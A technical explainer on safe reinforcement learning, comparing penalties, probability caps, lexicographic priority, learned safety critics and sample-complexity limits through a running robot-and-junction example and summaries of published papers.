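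Choosing an extremely high factor as a precaution can slow computation, because the guaranteed running time of many algorithms grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Rounding can also hide the differences that the discount was supposed to preserve. At $\gamma = 1 - 2.5 \times 10^{-14}$, the values of the two constant risks differ by about $2 \times 10^{-11}$, far less than the usual stopping thresholds. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) therefore recommends a factor at or above the Blackwell threshold but not too close to 1. When the transition probabilities are known and the only goal is to minimise the event probability, a program can avoid the problem by first finding the safe states and then solving the undiscounted equation.

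## Combining avoidance with a task

An agent that receives only the event reward has no incentive to do anything useful. Where waiting is safe, as in the yard, it can wait forever. The designer therefore has to add a task, and can either add a penalty for the event to the task reward, limit the event's probability, or give avoiding the event strict priority over the task.

A changed version of the robot's problem shows how these methods differ. Route A is still the crossing and Route B is still the detour, but the drive home from the yard is now free of risk, and roadworks often close it. On the detour, the robot still breaks with probability 0.04. It gets home with probability 0.50 and is otherwise stranded in the yard, unharmed. The robot can also stay at the junction.

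| Choice | Gets home | Breaks | Neither | Value with penalty $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | $0.90 - 0.10\,C$ |
| Route B | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.46 | $0.50 - 0.04\,C$ |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

### Adding a penalty to the task reward

The last column assumes a reward of 1 for getting home and $-C$ for breaking. Route A has a higher value than route B when $0.40 > 0.06\,C$, or when $C$ is below about 6.67. Route B is best from there up to 12.5. Above 12.5 the robot stays at the junction, so an owner who sets $C$ very high to be safe gets a robot that never leaves. One breakdown cancels out the reward from $C$ successful trips, so an owner who knows what a breakdown costs can work out the right $C$.

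Raising the penalty never makes the best policy more dangerous. Let $J$ be a policy's expected task reward and $p$ its event probability. Suppose a policy with $(J, p)$ is best at penalty $C$ and one with $(J', p')$ is best at a higher penalty $C'$. Then

$$J - Cp \ge J' - Cp' \qquad \text{and} \qquad J' - C'p' \ge J - C'p.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(C' - C)(p - p') \ge 0$, so $p' \le p$.

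Planning research has a similar problem with dead ends, which are states from which the agent can't reach the goal. For the robot, "broken" is a dead end, and so is the yard when the road is closed. Planners often look for the policy with the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal, but if every policy has some chance of hitting a dead end and incurring costs forever, every expected cost is infinite. One remedy is to let the agent quit at any time for a fixed penalty $D$. Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, prove that in any given environment a large enough $D$ ranks a policy with a higher chance of reaching the goal above one with a lower chance. They also prove that for every $D$ there is some environment where a policy with a lower chance ranks above one with a higher chance.

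The same is true of a penalty for a bad event. If both routes' chances of breaking the robot were divided by 100, to 0.001 and 0.0004, and their chances of getting it home stayed the same, the penalty above which route B scores higher than route A would rise from 6.67 to 667. Whatever penalty the designer fixes in advance, dividing the risks by a large enough number makes route A score higher.

If the total task reward always lies between 0 and 1, a fixed penalty $C$ gives a weaker guarantee in every environment by limiting the avoidable risk to $1/C$. Suppose the best policy at this penalty has event probability $p$ and expected task reward $J$, and another policy has $p'$ and $J'$. Then $p - p' \le (J - J')/C \le 1/C$. With $C = 100$, the best policy never accepts more than one percentage point of avoidable risk. This may be enough for the designer, since the remaining mistakes are small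 in absolute terms. The guarantee does not hold if the task reward is unbounded.

### When a finite penalty is enough

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which a finite penalty rules out the event without reducing task performance. The paper considers deterministic processes with bounded rewards and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. The process must start inside the viability kernel, which is the set of states from which some policy avoids failure forever. Failure is inevitable from every state outside the kernel, and there must be a number $T$ such that failure from any of these states occurs within $T$ steps.

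Under these conditions there is a finite threshold for the penalty. Above it, every optimal policy avoids failure and earns as much task reward as any policy that avoids failure can. The proof compares doomed states with safe ones. If a doomed state yields a task reward of at most $R \ge 0$ per step, its value is at most

$$R\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} - C\gamma^{T}.$$

Raising $C$ lowers this bound without limit but doesn't change the value of the best safe policy, which never incurs the penalty. Above some finite $C$, entering a doomed state is therefore worse than any safe alternative.

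The factor $\gamma^{T}$ means that slow failures need large penalties. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this in continuous time with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses reward at a rate of 1 until it reaches the far end of the shelf, and gains reward at a rate of 1 while falling off the near edge. In their setting, a fall lasting one unit of time requires a penalty of about 4.4, and the same formula gives about 39 for a fall lasting three units.

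Badly designed task rewards also raise the threshold. In another of their examples, a satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, and the discount factor is 0.6. If the only task reward is 1 at the desired equilibrium, any positive penalty is enough. If the satellite instead receives 1 whenever it is near the right altitude, at any speed, it can collect rewards in some states from which failure is unavoidable, and the threshold rises to 111. With a reward function that subtracts reward for high speed and thrust, even in safe states, the threshold is 136.

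The theorem does not cover the choice between routes A and B, because both carry some risk and the robot's environment is random. Massiani and colleagues expect the result to extend to random disturbances if some policy can still avoid failure with certainty. The robot has such a policy, which is to stay at the junction, so a sufficient penalty exists (anything above 12.5), but under that penalty the robot avoids failure by giving up the task.

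### Capping the probability

The owner can cap the risk instead of choosing an exchange rate, for example by requiring that the robot break with probability at most 0.07. Route A exceeds this cap, and route B meets it but gets the robot home only half the time. Choosing between them with a fair coin breaks the robot with probability 0.07 and gets it home with probability 0.70, the highest any policy can achieve under the cap. Randomising therefore raises the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.70, although it never helps when the only aim is to minimise the probability of the bad event.

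The standard way to solve such a problem is to turn the cap back into a penalty. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the price per unit of risk at which the cap stops being a burden. The solver looks for the $\lambda \ge 0$ that minimises

$$\max_{\pi}\ \bigl[\,J(\pi) - \lambda\,(p(\pi) - 0.07)\,\bigr].$$

Here $\lambda = 0.40/0.06 \approx 6.67$, the same value as before, and the minimum is 0.70. The multiplier is also the rate at which the chance of getting home rises as the cap loosens, so an extra 0.01 of permitted risk raises that chance by about 0.067.

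| Cap | Best policy | Gets home | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | B or stay, with equal probability | 0.25 | 12.5 |
| 0.04 | B | 0.50 | 6.67 to 12.5 |
| 0.07 | A or B, with equal probability | 0.70 | 6.67 |
| 0.15 | A | 0.90 | 0 |

The multiplier alone does not determine the policy. At a penalty of exactly 6.67, route A, route B and every mixture of them have the same value. A program that maximises the penalised reward may return route A, which breaks the cap, or route B, which succeeds too rarely. At any other penalty, it never returns the even mixture. Massiani and colleagues conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to tasks that allow some risk. The difficulty disappears when the permitted risk is zero, because the cap amounts to a ban on leaving the viability kernel.

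The cap must also apply to the probability of the event, which the undiscounted event reward measures. The usual theory of constrained Markov decision processes caps an expected total cost, such as the expected number of visits to unsafe states. Without the end state, that number includes repeated visits, so a cap of 0.07 can exclude a policy that stays safe in 99 per cent of runs but spends ten steps in an unsafe area in the rest. With a discount, the cap can admit a policy that is certain to cause the event, if the event comes late enough.

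### Tossing the coin once

A single toss of the fair coin decides between routes A and B. If the robot can try repeatedly, its probability of success can depend on whether it tosses the coin once at the start or again at every step. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) proves that the difference between the two probabilities can be arbitrarily close to 1.

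Their example can be pictured as a robot trying to cross a busy road to get home. Each attempt leaves it at the junction with probability 0.9, gets it home with probability 0.095 and breaks it with probability 0.005. If it keeps trying, it eventually breaks with probability 0.005/0.1 = 0.05. Suppose the cap on this probability is 0.0475. Any stationary policy that attempts the crossing, however rarely, has an eventual risk of 0.05. The only stationary policy within the cap therefore never attempts it, so the robot never gets home.

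The robot can toss a biased coin once, before its first try. With probability 0.95 it then keeps trying until it is home or broken, and otherwise it never tries. Its risk is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, exactly at the cap, and it gets home with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. A simple limit on the number of tries does almost as well. If the robot gives up after 28 tries, it stays within the cap and gets home with probability 0.900.

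Omidi and colleagues find the best policy in the general case with a linear program whose unknowns are the long-run fractions of time the process spends on each state and action. The process can't leave the goal or the forbidden set, so the fraction of time it spends in either one equals the probability of ever reaching it. This makes both the objective and the cap linear. They use the solution to construct two stationary policies and a rule for randomly switching once from one to the other.

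The method was tested on a ship that has to reach a port through a windy river without hitting an island or the banks. The ship can anchor safely in shallow water.

| Cap on the risk of an accident | Reaches port | Anchors forever | Has an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.867 | 0.050 |
| 0.15 | 0.401 | 0.449 | 0.150 |
| 0.35 | 0.669 | 0 | 0.331 |

Under the strictest cap, the ship usually stays put, as the robot does under a high penalty. The gain from switching was modest in this example. The switching policy reached the port up to 16 per cent more often than the stationary policy built from the same solution (0.160 against 0.138 at a cap of 0.068), and at several other caps the two did equally well. The linear program models the river as a finite grid, so its guarantees hold for the grid but not necessarily for a real ship.

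When a coin toss chooses the route, the robot's risk is within the cap only if it is calculated before the toss. Once the coin has sent the robot down route A, its risk is 0.10, which is above the cap. The owner of a thousand robots may accept this because they care about the average, but the owner of a single robot might object.

### Requiring success

A limit on accidents still allows the agent to do nothing. The designer can instead require the agent to reach its goal without an accident with at least a given probability, and then minimise a quantity such as energy use. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning such policies by trial and error.

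Their method estimates a function $V$ for the current policy that satisfies

$$V(s) = \max\bigl\{h(s),\ \min\{g(s),\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\}\bigr\}.$$

The function $h$ equals $M$ in unsafe states and $-M$ elsewhere, while $g$ equals $-M$ at the goal and is positive elsewhere. Where $V$ is negative, $-V/M$ is a lower bound on the probability of arriving safely. Discounting makes this bound too low when the agent takes many steps to arrive. If the agent is certain to arrive safely after 100 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is only 0.37. Pan and colleagues therefore divide the bound by the average of $\gamma^{T}$ over successful runs, where $T$ is the arrival step. This gives the correct probability of 1 in the example, but in general the result is an estimate and no longer a guaranteed bound.

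In states where the estimate meets the required probability, the program tries to lower the cost without lowering the chance of success. In other states, it only tries to raise the chance of success. With a required probability of 0.5, it reached the goal in 78 per cent of runs on a steering task and 89 per cent on a simulated aircraft. An earlier method designed for deterministic environments reached it in 62 and 74 per cent of runs with the same amount of training.

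Pan and colleagues also varied the required probability for a simulated one-legged robot with noisy movements. When the required probability was 0, the robot learned to stand almost still, at very low cost. Values between 0.1 and 0.7 produced high success rates at moderate cost. At 0.8 and above, the cost rose sharply, but the success rate hardly improved.

This kind of requirement treats breaking and being stranded as equally bad. If the robot at the junction has to get home with probability 0.6, it must take route A at least a quarter of the time, which raises its risk of breaking from 0.04 to at least 0.055. A designer who thinks breaking is worse than being stranded needs a separate cap on the probability of breaking, as in the ship example.

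### Avoidance first, then the task

Under strict priority, the designer doesn't name any price or cap. The agent considers only policies that attain the minimum event probability, and among those it chooses the one that does the task best. Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives*, show how to compute such a policy with existing model checkers:

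1. Compute $p_{\min}(s)$ for every state, and remove the states where it equals 1.
2. Remove every action that does not attain the minimum in the Bellman equation for $p_{\min}$.
3. Change the remaining transition probabilities to
$$P'(s' \mid s,a) = P(s' \mid s,a)\,\frac{1-p_{\min}(s')}{1-p_{\min}(s)}.$$
4. Find the best policy for the task in the reduced process.

The new probabilities describe the process given that the event never happens, so the last step optimises the task over safe paths only. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues prove the method correct when the task is to maximise the average reward per step. The method relies on every greedy policy for avoidance being optimal, so the second step leaves exactly the policies that minimise the event's probability.

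In the earlier version of the robot's problem, where the drive from the yard breaks the robot with probability 0.0625, crossing and the detour both have a risk of 0.10, so the method removes neither action. The value of $1 - p_{\min}$ is 0.9375 in the yard and 0.90 at the junction, so the new probability of reaching the yard on the detour is 0.96 × 0.9375/0.90 = 1. Both routes are certain to get the robot home in the reduced process. If the task is to get there quickly, the robot crosses, which takes one step instead of two.

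The paper's experiments address a related problem, in which a policy must first maximise the probability of reaching a target and then minimise the expected number of steps on the runs that reach it. A robot crosses a frozen lake, where it may slip sideways into a hole. On 100 random 10 × 10 layouts, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues compared their method with the model checker Storm, which maximised only the probability. Both always had the same chance of success, but Storm's policy took at least twice as many steps in nine layouts out of ten, and at least a thousand times as many in 23 per cent of them. On one layout, the expected number of steps was 13 with their method and 149,358 with Storm. A policy that is optimal for the first goal alone can therefore be too slow to be useful in practice, and adding the second goal fixes this without lowering the probability of reaching the target.

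Strict priority has its own weakness, because the task matters only when risks are tied. If the drive from the yard had a risk of 0.0624 instead of 0.0625, the method would remove the crossing, however long the detour took. In the version with roadworks, it would remove both routes and leave the robot at the junction. Freire and Delgado prove that strict priority can accept an arbitrarily large increase in cost for an arbitrarily small gain in probability. In their example, a person who wants to cross a river walks 10,000 metres to a bridge, because swimming from any nearer point carries some risk of being swept over a waterfall.

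Freire and Delgado propose a compromise that limits how much the cost can matter. A run with total cost $c$ is worth $u(c)$, plus a bonus $K$ if it reaches the goal. The function $u$ falls as the cost rises but always stays within a range of width $U$. A policy with a lower success probability $P'$ can then be preferred to one with $P$ only if

$$\frac{P'}{P} > \frac{K}{U+K}.$$

With $U = 1$ and $K > 89$, for example, a policy with a success probability of 0.90 always ranks above one with 0.89, even if its cost is a thousand times as high. Unlike a penalty for quitting, the bonus guarantees this in every environment. However, the best action may depend on the cost accumulated so far, so the state has to include it.

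### Penalising warning states

Penalising warning states, where the bad event has not happened but has become more likely, can lead an agent to take a more dangerous route. A designer may want to add such penalties because bad events are often rare. In the original example, the yard is a warning state, because the drive home from there breaks the robot with probability 0.04. If the designer gives a reward of −0.04 for passing through the yard, the value of the detour falls from −0.0784 to −0.0784 − 0.96 × 0.04 = −0.1168, which is below the −0.10 for crossing. The robot then crosses, although crossing is more dangerous, because the designer has counted the risk of the drive twice. If the designer instead marks the yard as a bad state, the detour has the value −1. Both changes push the robot towards routes whose dangers come without warning.

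The mistake is to treat a state's value as if it were a reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study the same mistake with positive rewards in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Their example has three states: a common state with reward 0, a stepping stone with reward −1 and a goal with a large reward $M$. The agent moves from the common state to the stepping stone with a small probability $\epsilon$ per step. From the stepping stone, it can stay or move to the goal, which leads back to the common state.

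With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the best policy keeps moving and earns about 0.97 per step on average. If the designer gives the stepping stone a reward of 5 because it leads to the goal, staying there forever earns 5 per step, while moving on earns only about 1.03. The agent stays, and its true average reward is −1, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a little value into the reward has this effect if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. They also point to an agent that learned the video game Montezuma's Revenge from such a reward function. It climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.

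Penalties for warning states can also have the opposite effect and make the agent rush out of a state where it should stay. Suppose a warning light comes on and a safe repair takes 30 steps, each with a penalty of −0.04. The repair has a value of −1.2 and breaking down immediately has a value of −1, so the best policy is to break the robot on purpose.

Reward functions learned from human judgements can contain such penalties even if nobody wrote them. In a common method, people compare short clips of behaviour, and a program searches for rewards that explain their choices. Marklund and colleagues show that the learned reward can equal the value plus a constant if people consider what is likely to happen after the clip ends, but the program treats their choices as judgements of the clip alone. For example, a person who watches the robot enter the yard and thinks of the drive ahead would lower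 the yard's learned reward.

An early penalty is harmless if the event is already certain whatever the agent does, because marking such a state as bad leaves every policy's event probability unchanged. In the discounted setting of Massiani and colleagues, it even helps to penalise the earliest such state, because the penalty is then discounted less. For states that the agent can still escape from, the designer can use a method that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the undiscounted reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. With $\Phi(\text{yard}) = -0.04$ and $\Phi = 0$ elsewhere, the robot loses 0.04 on entering the yard and regains it on leaving, so the detour keeps its value of −0.0784. A robot that waits in the yard forever never regains the 0.04, so it ends up with −0.04 instead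 of 0.

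## Learning the probability of the event from experience

All the methods so far need the transition probabilities. Often nobody knows them, and the agent has only its experience of what followed each action. A program can use that experience to learn a safety critic, a function that estimates the probability of the bad event given a state and an action. Safety critics usually give positive numbers, so they estimate the negative of the action values under the event reward.

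### One update at a time

Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in $s'$. The program computes a target from this one step,

$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s' \in B \\ \gamma\, q(s',a') & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $q$ is the critic's current estimate and $a'$ is the action that the current policy takes in $s'$. It then moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the target:

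$$q(s,a) \leftarrow q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(y - q(s,a)\bigr).$$

For example, suppose the original robot, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, takes the detour and reaches the yard. The critic already has the correct value of 0.04 for driving home from the yard and estimates 0.05 for the detour. The target is 0.99 × 0.04 = 0.0396, so the estimate for the detour falls slightly, to 0.049. If the robot had broken on the way, the target would have been 1 and the estimate would have risen to 0.145. Since the robot breaks on 4 per cent of these trips, the average target is 0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × 0.0396 ≈ 0.0780, and over many trips the estimate settles around this number. Without the discount it would settle around 0.0784.

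The critic's estimate never settles completely while $\alpha$ stays at 0.1. The rare jumps give it a standard deviation of about 0.043, twice the true difference in risk between the two routes. With $\alpha = 0.001$ the standard deviation is about 0.004, but the critic then needs thousands of trips to learn anything.

A robot with cameras and many joints has too many states for a table, so a neural network computes $q$ instead. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error $(y - q(s,a))^2$, which is smallest on average when $q(s,a)$ equals the mean target. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna et al., 2021) gives this loss with the estimate inside the target computed by a separate copy of the network, which is a common refinement. When this copy lags behind the network being trained, the targets do not shift with every update.

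### What the number means

Because the target uses the current policy's next action, the critic estimates the event probability under that policy, which can be well above the minimum achievable by any policy. For example, if the robot can wait safely in the yard after taking the detour, the minimum event probability is 0.04, but a critic trained on a policy that drives home estimates it at about 0.078.

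A program can estimate the minimum probability by using $\min_{a'} q(s',a')$ in the target. This causes an error in the other direction, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. Suppose two actions both have a true risk of 0.05, and each estimate is independently 0.02 too high or 0.02 too low with equal probability. The lower estimate is 0.03 three times out of four and 0.07 otherwise, so it averages 0.04. Without a discount, this version can also get stuck at a wrong solution if its starting values are too high, as value iteration did.

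Discounting lowers a safety critic's estimate of the event probability, especially when the event comes late. Evaluating the current policy rather than the safest one raises the estimate. The estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the minimum event probability.

The estimate also assumes that the agent will keep following the same policy. Suppose a robot can collect a reward by making a jump that breaks it with probability 0.01. During training it jumps once and then goes home, so the critic estimates the risk of jumping as 0.01. If a new policy attempts a hundred jumps, this estimate stays below a limit of 0.02 at every jump, but the robot breaks with probability $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$.

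*EigenSafe* (2025) points out that two common kinds of learned safety measure, value functions from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability and learned control barrier functions, do not inherently correspond to the probability of staying safe. A designer who sets a limit of 0.05 on such a score therefore doesn't know what risk it permits. Scores meant as probabilities can also need correcting. Pan and colleagues compared their discounted estimates with the true probability of arriving safely and found that their correction for arrival time made the estimates much less pessimistic.

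### Filtering actions with a critic

Two papers from 2020 used safety critics to prevent failures while a robot was still learning. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) divides the learning into two phases. In the first, the critic is trained while the robot practises an easier task in a setting where failures do little harm, such as a simulator. In the second, the robot learns a harder task while the critic filters its actions. The program draws several actions from the policy, discards those whose estimated risk is above a limit, and chooses among the rest. If all of them are above the limit, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

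Early in training, the policy chooses many unsafe actions, so even a safe action is often followed by a failure a few steps later, and a critic trained on all of this experience overestimates the probability of failure. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on runs in which it was already filtering the actions. In the first phase, they also prefer actions whose estimated failure probability is just below the limit, because these give the most information about where the limit lies. Their target depends on whether the current state is bad, rather than the next one, which multiplies every estimate made before a failure by one more factor of $\gamma$.

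They tested the method on three simulated tasks. In the first, an agent had to reach a goal either by a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer way around them. It fell on 1 per cent of attempts while learning. With a risk limit of 0.05 it went around the pits, and with a limit of 0.2 it took the bridge. In the second task, a four-legged robot that could already walk at 0.3 metres per second had to learn to walk at 0.4. It fell about 5 per cent of the time, about a third as often as with the same learning method without a critic. In the third, a robot hand had to turn a cube without dropping it. The hand dropped the cube less often with the filter than with any other method, but it became better at turning the cube without the filter.

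*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains the critic to overestimate risk. An added loss term raises the critic's estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the recorded data. The two effects roughly cancel for familiar actions, but an action the robot has never tried gets a higher risk estimate than it would from the data alone. Before each step, the program redraws the action up to 100 times, stopping once the estimated risk is below a limit.

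The limit changes during training. It equals $(1-\gamma)(\chi - \hat{V})$, where $\chi$ is the permitted failure rate per episode and $\hat{V}$ is the failure rate in the previous round of training. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\chi = 0.03$ and a recent failure rate of 0.01, the program accepts only actions with an estimated risk of at most 0.0002. If the recent rate is above 0.03, the limit is negative, so no action meets it and the robot takes the action with the lowest estimated risk.

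On five simulated tasks, including pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs, the method reduced failures by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier methods for safe exploration. It was also compared with an ordinary learner whose task reward included a penalty of 10 for failure. Some of the earlier methods came close to zero failures in the end, but the conservative critic did so sooner. Even with $\chi = 0$, the robots failed a number of times, mostly early on, when the critic was still inaccurate.

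Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the failure probability after each policy update. One term in the bound is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\delta$ limits how far the policy may change in one update and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average change in risk that the new actions cause in any state. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this term is about 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$. The bound therefore exceeds 1, and gives no information, unless the changes in risk are tiny or the critic's deliberate overestimate, which the bound subtracts, is large enough to offset them. The experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

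Both methods need failures to learn from, but Luo and colleagues point out that the more failures an agent generates, the less it has protected itself. They therefore use records of failures from other environments, such as robots with different worn or weakened parts. They train the critic so that a few further updates adapt it to a new robot, for which they have 10 to 100 times less data. In simulation, this reduced failures in the new environment by up to a factor of two.

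### Critics from 2025 and 2026

*Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) learns the probability without computing one estimate from another. For each recorded state and action, the program draws a number of steps from a geometric distribution and checks whether the robot was still unharmed after that many steps. A network learns to predict the result. This applies the interpretation of discounting as a random stopping time directly to the data. The resulting probability, which Li and colleagues call the survival mass, equals one minus the discounted event probability under the mixture of policies that produced the recorded runs.

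They use it to correct a method that teaches robots to reach goals by treating the states they happened to visit as if those had been their goals. The older method gives every recorded run the same total weight, even if the robot fell almost at once. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the future of a robot that survives for five more steps should count for only $1 - 0.99^5 \approx 0.05$ of a full run, so the older method gives it about twenty times too much weight. Robots trained this way often rush to the goal and fall over when they get there. The corrected method weights each run by its survival mass and favours actions with a higher survival mass. In each of twelve simulated tasks with wheeled, four-legged and humanoid robots, its average time at the goal was at least as long as the older method's, and in nine it was clearly longer. It treats a run that reaches the time limit as a survival, so its estimates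 for the last part of a run are somewhat optimistic.

A fixed horizon can replace the discount. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train several networks to predict whether a four-legged robot will stay up for the next $H$ steps, and give more weight to the most pessimistic predictions. They then use a formula to find the smallest change to the intended action that keeps the predicted safety from falling too fast. In simulations with random pushes and rough ground, their robots succeeded more often than robots trained by a standard method, with or without a safety filter that looked only one step ahead. A longer horizon gave earlier warnings, but the predictions were harder to learn and could make the robot too cautious.

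Failures become rare as the robot improves, so Ju and colleagues store them separately and include a fixed share of them in every batch of training data. This keeps the networks able to recognise failures, but it also inflates the predicted risk. If 1 per cent of the recorded states precede a failure and the program raises their share to half, a network trained only to classify the states will assign a risk of about 50 per cent to a state whose true risk is 1 per cent. The ranking of states by risk stays the same, which is enough for a filter with a tuned limit, but the numbers are no longer event probabilities.

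Another new critic, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), applies the estimate to options, which are courses of action that last several steps, so it can reject a dangerous plan before the agent starts on it. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) reports policies that never entered an unsafe state on a grid task and a driving task, while two earlier methods often entered one. In both tasks, some emergency action can keep the agent safe with certainty, so zero risk was achievable from the start. The robot at the junction has no such action unless it can wait.

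### Clean runs and rare events

A designer can also measure the risk of a finished policy directly, by running it many times and counting failures. If the event has probability $p$ in each independent run, the probability of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a clean record would have a probability of only 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

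To show that the probability is below 1 in 10,000, the designer therefore needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the designer needs about 47,000 runs in total.

Li and colleagues averaged their results over 128 parallel simulations. Even if none of the 128 robots had failed, this would only show that the failure probability was below about 2.3 per cent. Mid-air collisions occur once per 650 million flight hours, so demonstrating the current safety level from flights without a collision alone would take about two billion hours.

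Comparing two policies can also take many runs. For the difference between crossing (0.10) and the detour (0.0784) to be twice its standard error, the robot's owner would need about 1,400 trips on each route and would lose about 250 robots in total.

The bound applies to one policy that the designer chose before the test. Suppose a team tests 20 policies, each with a true risk of $3/n$, and keeps any that never reaches the bad event in $n$ runs. Each policy has about a 5 per cent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent. To apply the bound to a policy it kept, the team has to test that policy again with new runs.

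### Why no fixed number of samples is enough

A run in which the bad event hasn't happened must also end before it can be counted as safe, because the undiscounted event reward covers the whole future. A machine that has worked for a million steps can still break on the next one. This is why, as Alur and colleagues found, no fixed number of samples guarantees a nearly optimal policy without further assumptions.

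A machine has two states, "running" and "broken". At every step, the operator must hold down the left or the right switch. One switch is harmless, and the other breaks the machine with a tiny probability $p$ per step. Holding the harmless switch forever has value 0, while holding the other forever has value −1, however small $p$ is. The operator doesn't know which switch is which, but may first try them $N$ times in total, restarting the machine after any breakdown.

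With probability at least $(1-p)^N$, the machine never breaks during the trials. The operator then has no evidence about which switch is dangerous. Any rule for choosing between them must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two possible arrangements. Tossing a coin once and keeping to the result doesn't help, since that policy has a risk of 1/2. To be nearly optimal with probability at least $1 - \delta$ in both arrangements, the operator therefore needs $\tfrac12 (1-p)^N \le \delta$, or

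$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 2,300 trials if $p = 0.001$ and 2.3 million if $p = 10^{-6}$. Since $p$ is unknown and can be even smaller, no fixed $N$ is always enough.

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) derives this lower bound from a similar example with three states, and extends the analysis to all goals stated in linear temporal logic (LTL), the most common temporal logic. Its theorem states that if a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a path meets the goal, as with "do not break in the next 100 steps", a program can learn a nearly optimal policy with a number of samples that depends only on the goal, the size of the process and the required accuracy and confidence. For every other goal, including "never break", no program can do so in all processes.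 When Yang and colleagues ran several existing learning programs on such examples, with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001, the number of samples needed for a 90 per cent chance of a good policy rose steeply as $p$ fell.

This result does not apply to discounted values. What happens after $H$ steps can change the discounted return by at most $\gamma^H$, so a long enough initial segment of a path determines the return to any desired accuracy. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) proves that every objective with this property is learnable with guarantees if a computer can also work out how long the segment must be. The undiscounted event reward lacks this property because, however long a path has avoided the event, its return can still be 0 or −1.

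### What the learner has to know

A lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities removes the obstacle. Suppose the operator knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001. A dangerous switch would then have less than a 5 per cent chance of going through 2,995 trials without a breakdown. If a switch does so, the operator can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its risk is exactly zero. Without the lower bound, the same trials only show that the risk is at most about 0.001 per step, and a risk of that size would still make a breakdown certain in the long run.

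Srinivasan and colleagues make a similar assumption to prove that their filter keeps the risk below its limit. They assume that every transition into a failure state has either zero probability or a probability above a threshold, which they write with the same symbol as the risk limit. If the threshold and the limit are equal, a limit of 0.05 violates the assumption in the robot example, because driving from the yard breaks the robot with probability 0.04.

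A lower bound of this kind is realistic for a network protocol that makes its random choices with known probabilities. It is much harder to justify for a physical robot, because nobody has seen the robot's rarest failures. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, instead use the recurrence time $T$, the number of steps after which a run has, with high probability, entered a set of states that it will never leave and visited each of them twice. By then, the run's long-term behaviour is clear. Given $T$, the number of samples the learner needs grows only polynomially with $T$ and the size of the process.

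A lower bound on the transition probabilities also gives an upper bound on the recurrence time, but a very loose one. For the machine with two switches, with a minimum transition probability of 0.001 and a permitted error of 0.05, the formula gives about 15 million steps, while the true recurrence time is about 3,000. The sample sizes are also conservative. For a small grid task with 12 states and a recurrence time of 19, the theory requires about 71 million trials of each action in each state. The program took about 40 minutes, and Perez and colleagues never saw it return a suboptimal policy.

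If the learner does not know the smallest probability, it can guess. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives a program that works in stages, assuming a smallest probability of 1/2 in the first stage, 1/4 in the second and so on. Each new stage also halves the permitted error and the permitted chance of a mistake. Eventually the guess falls below the true value, and the permitted error becomes smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best. Because the chances of a mistake add up to a finite number, with probability 1 only finitely many later stages go wrong, so the program returns only optimal policies from some stage onwards.

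The user can't tell when that stage has come. On nine standard verification problems, the policies typically stopped improving at stage 2. But on the one problem that Palasamudram and colleagues describe in detail, the program found a good policy long before it could prove that the policy was good, because the upper and lower bounds on the probability began to converge only around stage 16.

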